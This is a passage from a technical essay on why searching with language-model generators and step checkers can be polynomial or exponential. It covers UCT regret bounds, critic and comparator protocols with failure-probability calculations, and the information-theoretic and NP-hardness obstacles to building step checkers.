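where $n$ is the number of visits to the next node on the path and $m$ is the number of visits to the node before it. The requirement applies at every level, so the exponentials pile up on top of each other.

Coquelin and Munos put the number of nested exponentials at $D-1$. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found that the proof overlooked the nodes near the end of the path, where visit counts are too small for the exponential growth to begin. They repaired it by showing that the counts at least double with each level towards the root, so the exponentials begin closer to the root and number about $D-3\log_2 D-3$. With 20 steps, the node four steps from the root needs at least 32,768 visits before the program first sees the reward of 1. The node above it then needs at least $6\times10^{17}$, and the one above that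 more than $e$ to the power of 700 trillion. For AlphaZero's rule, the repaired argument gives a double exponential. With 20 steps and a typical setting for the bonus, that is at least $2^{256}$ trials, whereas checking every leaf of the tree would take about a million.

These results depend on misleading graded rewards, so they don't apply to a verifier that only accepts or rejects. With such a verifier, UCT is roughly as slow as uniform search. Orseau and Munos add that an algorithm can avoid the bound by never visiting a finished leaf twice, which is easy to arrange when the same steps always lead to the same answer.

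### When branching pays

The 20-bit string becomes easy to find if the verifier reports how many bits are right instead of only accepting or rejecting. The program can then start from any string, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the score, which takes at most 21 checks. The hidden-leaf argument no longer applies because a failed check now gives information about many strings at once.

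Rollouts also work here. A completion has 10.5 correct bits on average if the first bit is correct and 9.5 if it is wrong, and with 40 rollouts from each branch, the correct branch has the higher average about 98% of the time. With 100 rollouts from each branch at each of the 20 positions, 4,000 in all, the program recovers the whole string more than 99% of the time. The tree, the generator and the rollouts are the same as before, but the branches now differ enough to tell apart with a few dozen rollouts.

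Signals can also come from the partial answers themselves. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, have the language model split a problem into smaller goals, each with its own check, and score a partial answer by how many goals it has met. For a long calculation, one goal might be to get the sum in the brackets right. The program can then compare partial answers before any answer is complete, if the checks on the smaller goals are reliable.

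Even a few signals partway through a search can greatly reduce the work. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) consider a binary tree of depth 100 with a single correct leaf. Without further information, a search needs about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, node visits on average. Suppose instead that 1,000 nodes at depth 50 carry marks the program can recognise on arrival, and that the correct leaf is somewhere below one of them. The program can find all the marked nodes first and then search below each, which takes about $1001\times2^{51}$, or $2\times10^{18}$, visits in total. That is more than 500 billion times fewer than without the marks, even though 999 of the 1,000 are misleading.

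Marks help only if the search algorithm can use them. Levin tree search uses only length and probability, so it would still need at least $2^{99}$ visits in the worst case. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis's version in effect starts a new search from every marked node and divides its effort among them. They prove that with $q$ marked nodes, counting the root, and gaps of up to $a$ levels between them, no algorithm can guarantee an average below $(q+1)\,2^{a-1}$ visits. The number of visits therefore grows in proportion to the number of misleading marks, but exponentially with the length of the gaps. If the tree of depth 100 had a recognisable node at every tenth level of the correct path, and no misleading ones, the program would need about 20,000 visits.

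## How checkable steps make the search polynomial

If the program can recognise the right node at every level of the tree, not just at every tenth, it never has to search blindly. Botta and colleagues work out the simplest case in their Proposition 1. The task is to produce a string of $D$ zeros with a generator that flips a fair coin for each bit.

Sampling whole strings takes $D\,2^D$ generator calls on average. With a perfect step checker, the program can use tokenwise rejection sampling. It redraws each bit until the checker accepts it, as in the grid puzzle. Each position takes two draws on average, so the whole string takes $2D$ calls on average. For 20 bits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

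If coverage is at least $\alpha$ at every step, a step takes at most $1/\alpha$ draws on average, and an answer of $L$ steps takes at most $L/\alpha$. Best-of-k may need $1/\alpha^L$ complete answers. Checking each step removes the exponent because a bad draw means redrawing only that step, not the whole answer.

A program with a perfect checker could ignore the generator's probabilities and try every token at each position. Botta and colleagues point out that this takes at most $D$ times the vocabulary size in checks, which is again $2D$ for bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it could take 100,000 checks per position, while sampling from a generator with coverage 0.2 takes five draws on average.

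Tokenwise rejection sampling finds a correct answer, but it doesn't pick evenly among the correct answers. Suppose a string of three bits is correct if it contains at least one 0. There are seven such strings, and a fair-coin generator gives them equal probability. The checker accepts any first and second bit, because a 0 can still follow, and rejects only a third 1 after 11. So 110 has probability 1/4, while each of the other six strings has probability 1/8. This unevenness doesn't matter to someone who needs only one proof or one working program.

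### Propose, criticise and compare

The protocol of Sunkaraneni and colleagues is designed for step checkers that are much less reliable. It starts from an empty answer and repeats four operations until the answer is finished:

1. The generator proposes $k$ next steps.
2. Critics judge each proposal $m$ times, and the program drops any proposal that a critic rejects.
3. Comparators vote $r$ times on each pair of surviving proposals, and the majority decides which of the two wins.
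4. The program applies the proposal that wins the most pairs.

In the grid puzzle, suppose the second row begins with a 2 and the proposals for the next cell are 1, 3, 1 and 2. A critic that checks only for repeated digits rejects the 2 but accepts the 1s, even though a 1 there makes the puzzle impossible to complete. The comparators then vote on the three remaining proposals. If the 3 beats both 1s, it has two wins and each 1 has at most one, so the program writes the 3.

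The guarantee depends on three numbers, which must hold at every valid unfinished answer that the search can reach:

- **Coverage $\alpha$:** each proposal is sound with probability at least $\alpha$.
- **Critic edge $\beta$:** a critic rejects an unsound step with probability at least $\beta$ and never rejects a sound one.
- **Comparator edge $\sigma$:** given one sound and one unsound step, a comparator favours the sound one with probability at least $\tfrac12+\sigma$.

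The calls must also be independent once the partial answer and the proposals are fixed, so that repeating a call provides new information. A critic might, for example, run one test chosen at random from a large collection. If sound steps pass every test and unsound steps fail at least half of them, then $\beta$ is 0.5. A critic that always runs the same test gives the same verdict each time, so repeating it is useless. (If critics sometimes reject sound steps, repetition also risks losing the good proposals, and the calculation changes.)

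### The chance of an unsound step

The program can pick an unsound step in two ways. First, all $k$ proposals may be unsound, which happens with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^k$.

The second is that there is a sound proposal but an unsound one wins. Take one sound proposal $a$ and one unsound proposal $b$. For $b$ to cause trouble, it must get past all $m$ critic calls, which has probability at most

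$$(1-\beta)^m\le e^{-\beta m}.$$

Then $a$ must fail to win a majority of the $r$ votes against it. Each vote favours $a$ with probability at least $\tfrac12+\sigma$, so $a$ fails only if its share of the votes is at least $\sigma$ below the expected share. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the probability of this is at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. With a comparator that is right 60% of the time, the bound is about 14% for 100 votes and 0.03% for 400.

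The votes are independent of the critics' verdicts, so the probability that both things happen is at most the product, $e^{-\beta m-2r\sigma^2}$. There are fewer than $k^2$ pairs of a sound and an unsound proposal, so the probability that at least one pair goes wrong is at most $k^2e^{-\beta m-2r\sigma^2}$.

If no pair goes wrong, the winner has to be sound. Suppose $u$ unsound proposals survive the critics. Every sound proposal beats all of them and so has at least $u$ wins. An unsound proposal can beat only other unsound ones, which gives it at most $u-1$. It doesn't matter how the sound proposals do against each other. Adding the two kinds of failure gives the probability $\varepsilon$ of an unsound step:

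$$\varepsilon\le(1-\alpha)^k+k^2e^{-\beta m-2r\sigma^2}.$$

Either edge can make the second term small without the other, because the critic calls and the votes add up in the same exponent.

### Adding up the steps

Let $L$ be the rank of the empty answer. Each sound step lowers the rank by at least one, so a search that takes only sound steps reaches a correct answer in at most $L$ steps.

If the search fails, it took a first unsound step, and the partial answer was valid just before that step. The one-step bound applies there whatever the earlier steps were, so each step is the first unsound one with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Adding these bounds over the $L$ steps shows that the search fails with probability at most $L\varepsilon$.

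This argument holds even when later steps depend on earlier ones. A proof by induction has different later steps from a proof by contradiction, and one route may be much harder than the other. The argument covers both because $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ describe the worst partial answer on any route.

To keep the total failure probability below $\delta$, Sunkaraneni and colleagues allow $\delta/(2L)$ per step for missing proposals and the same for bad selection. It is then enough to take

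$$k\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{2L}{\delta},\qquad m\ge\frac{1}{2\beta}\ln\frac{2k^2L}{\delta},\qquad r\ge\frac{1}{4\sigma^2}\ln\frac{2k^2L}{\delta},$$

each rounded up to a whole number. One step takes $k$ proposals, up to $mk$ critic calls and up to $r$ votes on each of $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. The number of calls for the whole answer is of order

$$L\,(k+mk+rk^2).$$

This gives their polynomial guarantee, Corollary 3. If $L$, $1/\alpha$, $1/\beta$ and $1/\sigma$ grow at most polynomially in the problem size $n$, and each call takes polynomial time, then the total computation is polynomial in $n$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$. For instance, if an answer has $n$ steps and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ all equal $1/n$, the number of calls grows roughly as $n^5$, so doubling $n$ multiplies it by a little over 32.

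The protocol doesn't use the final verifier until the answer is finished, so the guarantee also holds when the verifier is hidden. A callable verifier allows retries. If runs are independent and each succeeds at least half the time, the chance that ten runs all fail is less than 1 in 1,000. If any run succeeds, the verifier can identify a correct answer.

### An answer with 20 steps

Suppose an answer has 20 steps, coverage is 0.2, critics reject half of the unsound steps, comparators are right 60% of the time, and the search may fail at most 5% of the time. Then $2L/\delta$ is 800, and the formulas give $k=34$, $m=14$ and $r=344$. Each step takes 34 proposals, up to 476 critic calls and up to 192,984 comparison votes, so the whole answer takes up to about 3.9 million calls.

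If coverage is exactly 0.2 at each of 20 steps, a complete answer is correct with probability $0.2^{20}$. Best-of-k then needs about $10^{14}$ complete answers on average to find a correct one.

Nearly all of the 3.9 million calls are comparisons, which are unnecessary with critics this good. An unsound proposal passes all 15 critic calls with probability $2^{-15}$, or about 1 in 33,000. With at most 34 unsound proposals, the probability that any passes is about 0.1%, which is within the allowance for one step. The program can therefore apply any proposal that passes, so it needs only $20\times(34+15\times34)=10{,}880$ calls.

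The gap between searching by steps and sampling whole answers grows quickly with length. The table keeps $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\sigma$ and the 5% limit the same:

| Steps | Calls, critics alone | Calls, critics and all pairs | Complete answers for best-of-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,500 | 1.4 million | $10^7$ |
| 20 | 10,880 | 3.9 million | $10^{14}$ |
| 40 | 25,160 | 9.7 million | $10^{28}$ |
| 80 | 62,320 | 26 million | $8\times10^{55}$ |

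Doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of calls by about two and a half, because each step also needs slightly more calls to keep the total failure rate at 5%.

### One checker can supply both edges

Sunkaraneni and colleagues show in Corollary 1 that a program can use a one-sided local verifier instead of separate critics and comparators. This verifier accepts every sound step and rejects each unsound one with probability at least $\beta$, so it already meets the condition for a critic.

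To use it as a comparator, the program runs it on both steps. If it accepts only one, that one gets the vote, and if it accepts both, a coin toss decides. The checker always accepts the sound step. It rejects the unsound one with probability at least $\beta$, and otherwise the sound step still has an even chance. The sound step therefore gets the vote with probability at least

$$\beta+\frac{1-\beta}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\beta}{2},$$

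which is an edge of $\beta/2$.

In the 20-step example, the checker's edge as a comparator is $\sigma=0.25$, but using it this way wastes calls. A critic call adds $\beta=0.5$ to the exponent in the one-step bound, while a vote takes two calls and adds only $2\sigma^2=0.125$. The program also has to repeat the votes for every pair, but needs to criticise each proposal only once per round. Comparisons are more useful when a step is hard to judge alone but it is easier to say which of two is better.

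### Fewer calls per step

The protocol draws all 34 proposals before it judges any. This guards against bad luck, but a sound proposal turns up after five draws on average. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove a similar theorem for a program that retries each step until a step checker accepts a proposal. They allow about

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{NL}{\delta}$$

rounds per step, where $N$ is the number of generators and each generator makes one proposal per round. If the checker has accepted nothing by then, the program outputs "I don't know". With one generator and the numbers above, the limit is 30 rounds.

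Suppose the program also stops judging a proposal at the first rejection, and keeps the first one to pass 11 critic calls in a row. On average, a step then takes at most five proposals. Rejecting the four unsound ones takes about eight critic calls, and accepting the sound one takes 11. The whole answer takes about 480 calls on average, counting both proposals and critic calls, and has a less than 4% chance of containing an unsound step. With a perfect checker, 100 proposals and 100 checks would be enough on average.

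The search can also combine several generators with different strengths. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a problem that needs some calculus, then a proof by induction and then a geometric argument. Each generator may be good at only one of these. The theorem requires only that, at each step, at least one generator has coverage $\alpha$. Sunkaraneni and colleagues allow the same for a set of prompts used in turn, which multiplies $k$ by the number of prompts.

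If the program has only comparators, a knockout tournament avoids the cost of comparing all pairs. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse such a tournament for complete answers. The program draws $N$ answers, pairs them at random, holds $K$ votes on each pair and sends the winners to the next round. If a single answer is correct with probability $p$, the tournament fails with probability at most

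$$(1-p)^N+\lceil\log_2N\rceil\,e^{-2K\sigma^2}.$$

The logarithm replaces $k^2$ because the program only has to keep one correct answer in the tournament. That answer has to beat any incorrect one it meets, but if it meets another correct one, either may go through. So at most one match per round has to be decided correctly, and there are $\lceil\log_2N\rceil$ rounds. The program makes at most $(K+1)N$ calls in total.

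The same tournament can choose among proposed steps. In the 20-step example without critics, 34 proposals per step and 424 votes per match are enough, so the whole answer takes about 280,000 calls. Comparing all pairs would take 7.7 million. A knockout bracket also needed fewer calls when Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested it on eight complete patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. It used 20 comparison calls per issue and solved 75.2% of the issues, while comparing all pairs used 78 calls per issue and solved 76.2%.

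A tournament among complete answers still needs at least one correct candidate. If each candidate is correct with probability $p = 0.2^{20}$, the tournament needs about $10^{14}$ candidates, however good the comparator is.

### How the guarantee is lost

Low coverage at a single step can make the whole search inefficient. If one of the 20 steps has coverage of one in a million, the program needs about 6.7 million proposals at that step, even if the other 19 are easy. If coverage halves each time the problem grows by one unit, $k$ doubles.

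Average coverage can also hide blind spots, where all the proposals for a step share a mistake, such as a misreading of the problem, that makes a sound step impossible. The blind-spot floor that Sunkaraneni and colleagues derive for complete answers now applies at each step. If each of 20 steps has a 0.5% chance of a blind spot, the search may fail about 10% of the time however many proposals it draws.

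Small edges require many calls, especially for comparators, because the number of votes grows as $1/\sigma^2$. If the comparators in the example were right 51% of the time instead of 60%, the all-pairs protocol would need 34,344 votes per pair and about 385 million calls in total. If the edge halves each time the problem size grows by one, the number of votes grows exponentially.

The checker also needs this edge on every unsound step, because an average over many steps may hide a few that always fool it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their version of this condition, which covers every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, is restrictive. If a comparator is right 90% of the time overall but usually picks one kind of plausible mistake over the correct answer, more votes will make that mistake more certain to win.

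Language models used as judges have systematic biases of this sort. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) tests two Qwen3 models as step checkers on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions. The models accepted wrong steps too often, and taking the majority verdict over several runs did little to improve their rejection of wrong steps. The protocol's critics use a stricter rule, under which one rejection is enough, but that rule can't help if the model accepts a particular wrong step every time.

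The number of steps may be too large even when every step is easy. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A simple rule gives the best next move, but solving the puzzle with 30 discs takes more than a billion moves.

A search may also take many steps because its checker doesn't test for progress. A proof can go on indefinitely with lines that are true but irrelevant, and a checker that tests only whether each line follows from the previous ones will accept them all. Balcan and colleagues note that their result is most relevant when the checker tests for progress as well as logical consistency. In the protocol of Sunkaraneni and colleagues, the rank provides the test for progress.

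Finally, the checks themselves may take too much computation. A program could test the first bit of a 20-bit secret by running the final verifier on all 524,288 completions. This step checker would be perfect, and the search would need very few calls to it. But each extra bit in the secret doubles the computation needed for the first check, so the checker itself performs an exponential search.

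## Why an easy final check need not give an easy step check

The polynomial guarantee requires a fast step checker, which a program may lack for two reasons. It may be missing a fact that decides which step is sound, or it may have all the facts but need an impractical amount of computation to use them. Botta and colleagues call these information-theoretic and computational obstacles, respectively.

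Suppose someone asks a language model for a function that reads dates such as 03/04/2026, without saying whether the day or the month comes first, and the held-out tests accept only one reading. Examining the model's drafts can't reveal which one, however long the search runs. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine whether each opening move wins, draws or loses with perfect play, but computing the answer would take far too long.

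### A bad option that looks like the others

In Proposition 1, Sunkaraneni and colleagues consider a one-step task in which a program must choose one of $M$ options. All are sound except one, $\theta$, which is secret. The generator proposes each option with probability $1/M$, whatever $\theta$ is, so the proposals give no information about $\theta$. Even if the program is given this description of the task and can draw any number of proposals, no critic or comparator has an edge for every possible $\theta$.

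The critic has no information about $\theta$, so it rejects option 3 with the same probability whether that option is sound or bad. If another option is the bad one, option 3 is sound, and the protocol's critics must never reject a sound step. That probability is therefore 0 even when option 3 is bad. The same holds for every option, so the critic never rejects anything.

A comparator choosing between options 3 and 5 must favour 5 with probability at least $\tfrac12+\sigma$ if 3 is bad, and favour 3 with at least that probability if 5 is bad. But it behaves the same way in both cases, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1. Since they must also add up to at least $1+2\sigma$, $\sigma$ can't be positive.

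The proposition rules out only an advantage that holds whatever the secret is, so a critic can still succeed by luck. One that always rejects option 3, for example, would be perfect if option 3 happened to be the bad one. Allowing the critic to reject some sound steps wouldn't give it that advantage, because it would reject option 3 just as often when that option was sound as when it was bad.

Real generators are rarely this uninformative. A model trained on many American programs may propose the month-first reading more often in an American project, in which case counting its proposals provides some evidence. Sunkaraneni and colleagues list other possible sources of evidence, including running the code, type information and a reviewer with relevant knowledge. For the date function, one sample file containing 25/12/2025 would show that the day comes first, since 25 cannot be a month.

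### What blind choices cost

A random pick is sound with probability $1-1/M$, which is 99% for $M=100$. If the program can call the final verifier, it can detect a bad pick and choose another option, so it always succeeds within two tries. Proposition 1 therefore shows that sound steps can be common and still impossible to recognise, but it doesn't show that the search is hard.

The cost comes from repetition. If each of $L$ steps has its own secret bad option, random picks are all sound with probability

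$$\left(1-\frac1M\right)^L.$$

For $M=100$, this is 37% after 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. For $M=2$, it is $2^{-L}$, or about 1 in a million after 20 steps.

With $M=2$, the task meets every other condition of the polynomial guarantee, because coverage is 1/2 at each step and there are only $L$ steps. But the choices form a secret string, so by the hidden-leaf bound, a program that can call the final verifier needs about $2^{L-1}$ checks on average. If the verifier is hidden, the program can submit only one answer, which is correct with probability $2^{-L}$ however much it computes. Neither result depends on an unproved conjecture.

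Whether a program is missing a fact depends on what it is allowed to read. Wei (2026), in *Information Accessibility Limits in Structured NP Search*, derives an exponential bound for locating a hidden defect in a matrix, but only by counting yes-or-no queries. A program could instead read the matrix entries that determine where the defect is.

### One step that contains a whole problem

When the program can read everything, the only possible obstacle is the amount of computation required, which computer scientists describe with a few standard terms. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid proves that the answer is yes. A question is *NP-complete* if it is in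 NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other question in NP. *NP-hard* problems are at least as difficult as NP-complete ones, but need not be yes-or-no questions.

Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any input makes a Boolean circuit output 1. The circuit combines input bits with AND, OR and NOT and produces one output bit. The problem is NP-complete. To check a proposed input, the final verifier only has to run the circuit on it once.

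Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a natural division of the task in which each step sets one input bit. A partial answer is valid if some setting of the remaining bits makes the output 1. The rank is the number of bits still to set, so every step lowers it. A step is therefore sound exactly when it leaves the partial answer valid.

For Proposition 2, take any circuit $\psi(u)$ and add one new input:

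$$C(x_0,u)=x_0\lor\psi(u),$$

where $\lor$ means OR. Setting $x_0=1$ makes the output 1 whatever the other bits are, so the empty answer is valid. Now consider the step $x_0=0$. After it, $C$ outputs 1 only if $\psi$ does, so the step is sound exactly when $\psi$ is satisfiable. A program that can judge this one step can decide circuit satisfiability.

For a small example, let

$$\psi=(u_1\lor u_2)\land(\lnot u_1\lor u_2)\land(u_1\lor\lnot u_2)\land(\lnot u_1\lor\lnot u_2),$$

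where $\land$ means AND and $\lnot$ means NOT. Each of the four settings of $u_1$ and $u_2$ makes a different bracket false, so $\psi$ is never 1 and the step $x_0=0$ is fatal. Without the last bracket, $u_1=u_2=1$ would work and the same step would be sound. With two bits it is easy to try every setting, but with 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$.

We should not expect even a weak critic to be fast. Suppose a fast critic never rejects a sound step and rejects each unsound one with probability at least $\beta$. We could then test whether $\psi$ is satisfiable by running the critic $\lceil\ln 3/\beta\rceil$ times on the step $x_0=0$ and declaring $\psi$ unsatisfiable if any run rejects. If $\psi$ is satisfiable, no run rejects. If $\psi$ is unsatisfiable, the probability that no run rejects is at most 1/3. The test takes 110 runs when $\beta=0.01$, and only polynomially many whenever $\beta$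 is at least one over a polynomial.

If such a critic existed, coNP would therefore be contained in RP. *coNP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof, such as whether a circuit is unsatisfiable. *RP* is the class for which a fast randomised algorithm never says "yes" wrongly and says "yes" at least half the time when that is the right answer. If coNP were contained in RP, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists expect.

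The circuit $C$ is still trivial to satisfy. A search can set $x_0=1$ and fill in the rest at random, and a comparator that always favours $x_0=1$ is good enough. So judging a step can be hard even when finding an answer is easy.

Comparators face a difficulty on other circuits. A valid partial answer stays valid with at least one of the two values for its next bit. If a fast comparator did better than chance at every such point, choosing each bit by majority vote over repeated runs would produce a satisfying input with high probability. The final verifier would confirm it, so this too would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

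### Why one checker must work for every step

Proposition 2 rules out a single fast critic that works on every circuit. For any one circuit $\psi$, a perfect critic for the step $x_0=0$ does exist. If $\psi$ is satisfiable, it is a one-line program that always accepts, and otherwise it is one that always rejects. Choosing between these two programs is difficult because it requires deciding whether $\psi$ is satisfiable.

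The definition of local identifiability is useful only if one fast procedure can check steps for all partial answers, given the partial answer and the proposed step. Computer scientists call this requirement *uniformity*. Without it, each partial answer could have its own checker. When there are only a few options per step, that checker could be a table of sound steps, which is fast to look up. Almost any task would then meet the definition, but the search would first have to find the right table, which is as hard as judging the steps.

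### A hard search with nothing hidden

Theorem 2 of Botta and colleagues uses a version of the knapsack problem, a task in which finding an answer is itself hard. Given a list of $D$ whole-number weights and a target, the program must choose weights that add up to exactly the target. A string of $D$ bits records which weights to take, and the final verifier adds them up.

The generator can be a fair coin or anything else that gives every string a positive probability. Any fast method of producing accepted strings would solve every knapsack problem of this kind, so producing them is NP-hard. The generator in their Theorem 1 contained a secret, but a fair coin has no secret, so the difficulty here is entirely computational.

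Among the weights 12, 19, 27, 35, 46 and 58, the only combination that adds up to 100 is 19 + 35 + 46. A program that searches for it by considering the weights in order must first decide whether to take the 12. Taking it leaves 88 to make from five weights that total 185, but none of their 32 combinations adds up to 88. With 60 weights, checking the first step this way could involve $2^{59}$ combinations, or more than $5\times10^{17}$.

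However, the program doesn't always have to try combinations. If all 60 weights are below 1,000, every total is below 60,000. The program can start from 0, add the weights one at a time and list the totals that each makes possible. It can then look up whether the remaining weights can make up the difference. Botta and colleagues call the problem "weakly" NP-hard because it is hard only when the weights have so many digits that the list of totals becomes too long. A fast step checker can depend on a detail, such as the size of the numbers, that doesn't affect how fast the final check looks.

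### With perfect step checks, the search is easy

Imagine an *oracle*, a device that instantly answers the question "can this partial answer be completed?" With it, a program can satisfy any satisfiable formula of $n$ variables in about $n$ questions:

1. Ask about the empty answer, and stop if it can't be completed.
2. Set the next variable to 0 and ask again.
3. If the answer is yes, keep the 0. If it is no, change it to 1, which must work because one of the two values does.
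4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every variable has a value.

Computer scientists call this a *search-to-decision reduction* because it turns finding a solution into a series of yes-or-no decisions. It takes at most $n+1$ questions.

The same method works for the knapsack example. After one question confirms that a solution exists, the program uses one more for each weight to decide whether to take it. The answers are no for 12, yes for 19, no for 27, yes for 35 and 46, and no for 58. With 60 weights it would need 61 questions, while there are about $10^{18}$ combinations to try.

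The reduction also works in reverse. A formula with some of its variables already set is a smaller formula, so a fast search could check a partial answer by trying to solve what remains. For satisfiability, finding solutions and checking steps perfectly are therefore equally hard, apart from a factor of about $n$. Building a perfect step checker first would not avoid the difficulty of solving satisfiability in general.

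### Equations that defeat sampling but not checking

Steps can sometimes be checked even when random completions almost never succeed, as with linear equations modulo 2. In this arithmetic the only numbers are 0 and 1, and $1+1=0$, so each equation specifies whether the number of 1s among certain unknowns is even or odd. The final verifier substitutes the proposed values and checks every equation.

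Suppose 100 equations in 100 unknown bits have exactly one solution. A random assignment is correct with probability $2^{-100}$. Even after the first 50 bits are right, a random rollout succeeds only about once in $10^{15}$ tries, so we can't use accept-or-reject rollouts to distinguish a good beginning from a bad one.

Counting how many equations a rollout satisfies doesn't help either. A random completion satisfies an equation exactly half the time if at least one of its unknowns is unset. So while every equation has an unset unknown, the average score is the same after a good beginning as after a bad one. In the tree-search example, by contrast, counting the correct bits of the secret string was enough to make rollouts useful.

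The equations themselves do provide a signal. Consider two of them:

$$a+c+d=0,\qquad b+c+d=1.$$

If a program sets $a=b=1$, neither equation alone rules this out, because $c$ and $d$ are not yet set. But adding the equations cancels $c$ and $d$ and leaves $a+b=1$. Since $1+1=0$, no values of $c$ and $d$ can turn this partial answer into a solution.

*Gaussian elimination* makes such deductions systematically. It uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the others, then repeats this with the next equation. To check a partial answer, the program substitutes the bits it has already set and runs elimination on the remaining unknowns. The partial answer can be completed unless this produces the contradiction $0=1$. For 100 unknowns, the check takes fewer than a million operations on single bits.

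This is a perfect step checker that runs in polynomial time. With a fair coin as the generator, tokenwise rejection sampling would find the solution after 200 draws on average, each followed by one check. (Nobody needs a search for this task, since elimination can also produce the solution directly.)

The step checker works only because the program can read the equations. If the program could only submit finished strings and learn whether they were right, and all strings were equally likely to be the solution, it would need about $2^{99}$ checks on average. Reading the rules inside a final verifier can therefore help a search far more than seeing only its verdicts. It also follows that failing to find any signal in samples doesn't show that a step checker is impossible.

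Changing each condition from a sum modulo 2 to an OR of three variables or their negations removes this advantage, because the problem becomes 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. On a formula with a single solution, accept-or-reject rollouts would look the same as they did with sums, but nobody knows a polynomial-time step checker that works for every formula.

### How much depends on unproved conjectures

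If P equals NP, Proposition 2 no longer applies. Deciding whether a partial answer can be completed is a problem in NP, since a completion that passes the final check proves that it can. Every fast final verifier whose rules a program can read would then give a polynomial-time step checker. Missing facts would still be an obstacle, because no amount of computation can recover a secret from data that doesn't depend on it.

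P versus NP remains open. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, and quote the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's view that a proof "is not far". Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also expects that they differ, but writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he does not expect to live to see a proof by a person or a machine.

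In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). This is an algebraic version of the conjecture that P and NP differ, for circuits that add and multiply. The proofs show that certain calculations need circuits of more than polynomial size, but they don't settle whether P and NP differ.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, but such running times can still grow faster than any polynomial. For example, $2^{\sqrt n}$ is 1,024 at $n=100$ and about $10^{30}$ at $n=10{,}000$. An NP-hardness result therefore supports the claim that no polynomial method exists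 unless P equals NP, but it doesn't establish that every method takes exponential time. The bounds for secret strings do prove exponential growth, because they count checks directly.

The refutation has had no practical effect on step checking so far. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

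### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-hardness is also a worst-case claim. Proposition 2 rules out a fast critic that works on every circuit, under the usual assumptions, but a search only needs a critic that works on the partial answers it visits. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P could differ from NP while satisfiability solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. Conversely, even if P equals NP, the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use.

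This is a good objection to using Proposition 2 to predict what happens in ordinary programming or mathematics. The proposition rules out a universal guarantee, but a critic that can check most of the steps in a real project may still be possible.

Some tasks also seem to be hard in typical cases, and much of encryption relies on this. Anyone with a message and its encrypted version can test a complete 128-bit key instantly, but for a well-designed cipher, no one knows a quick way to test whether the first 64 bits are right. Basu and Sabin noted in late November 2026 that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption.

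### Other ways to divide the task

Sunkaraneni and colleagues state Proposition 2 only "for this decomposition", in which each step sets one input bit. Dividing the same task differently might give steps that are easier to judge.

The grid puzzle from the first section shows how much the order of steps can matter. Suppose the program fills an $n$-by-$n$ grid in reading order. After $r$ complete rows, each column still lacks $n-r$ digits, and each digit is missing from $n-r$ columns. Because these two numbers are equal, the program can give every column a different missing digit, so another row always fits. A partial grid can therefore be completed exactly when its current row can be, and a standard matching algorithm decides that in polynomial time.

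If the program may fill the cells in any order, the step checker must handle grids with digits in arbitrary positions. Deciding whether such a grid can be completed is NP-complete. A fast step checker would solve this problem quickly, because a program could start with an empty grid, place the given digits one at a time and check each placement. The finished grids and the final verifier are the same if the cells must be filled in reading order, but a fast step check is known only for that order.

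Linear equations modulo 2 can also be solved in more convenient steps. Each step can add one equation to another to remove an unknown, instead of guessing a bit. Checking the addition is trivial, and the rank is the number of unknowns still to remove.

No way of dividing answers into steps can make search efficient on every instance of an NP-complete problem, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Suppose some division gave a fast generator, adequate coverage, useful edges and a polynomial number of steps on every solvable instance. By the polynomial guarantee, the search would find a solution to each of these instances with high probability, and the final verifier would confirm it. The search would then be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

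Changing the division can, however, change which condition fails. For a circuit with $n$ input bits and a single satisfying input, three divisions compare as follows:

| What one step does | Number of steps | Coverage | Step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses all the bits at once | 1 | $2^{-n}$ | Fast: run the circuit |
| Guesses one bit | $n$ | $1/2$ | No fast method known for all circuits |
| Tests the next input on a complete list | Up to $2^n$ | 1 | Fast: confirm that it was next and run the circuit |

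## What happens when step checks are sometimes wrong

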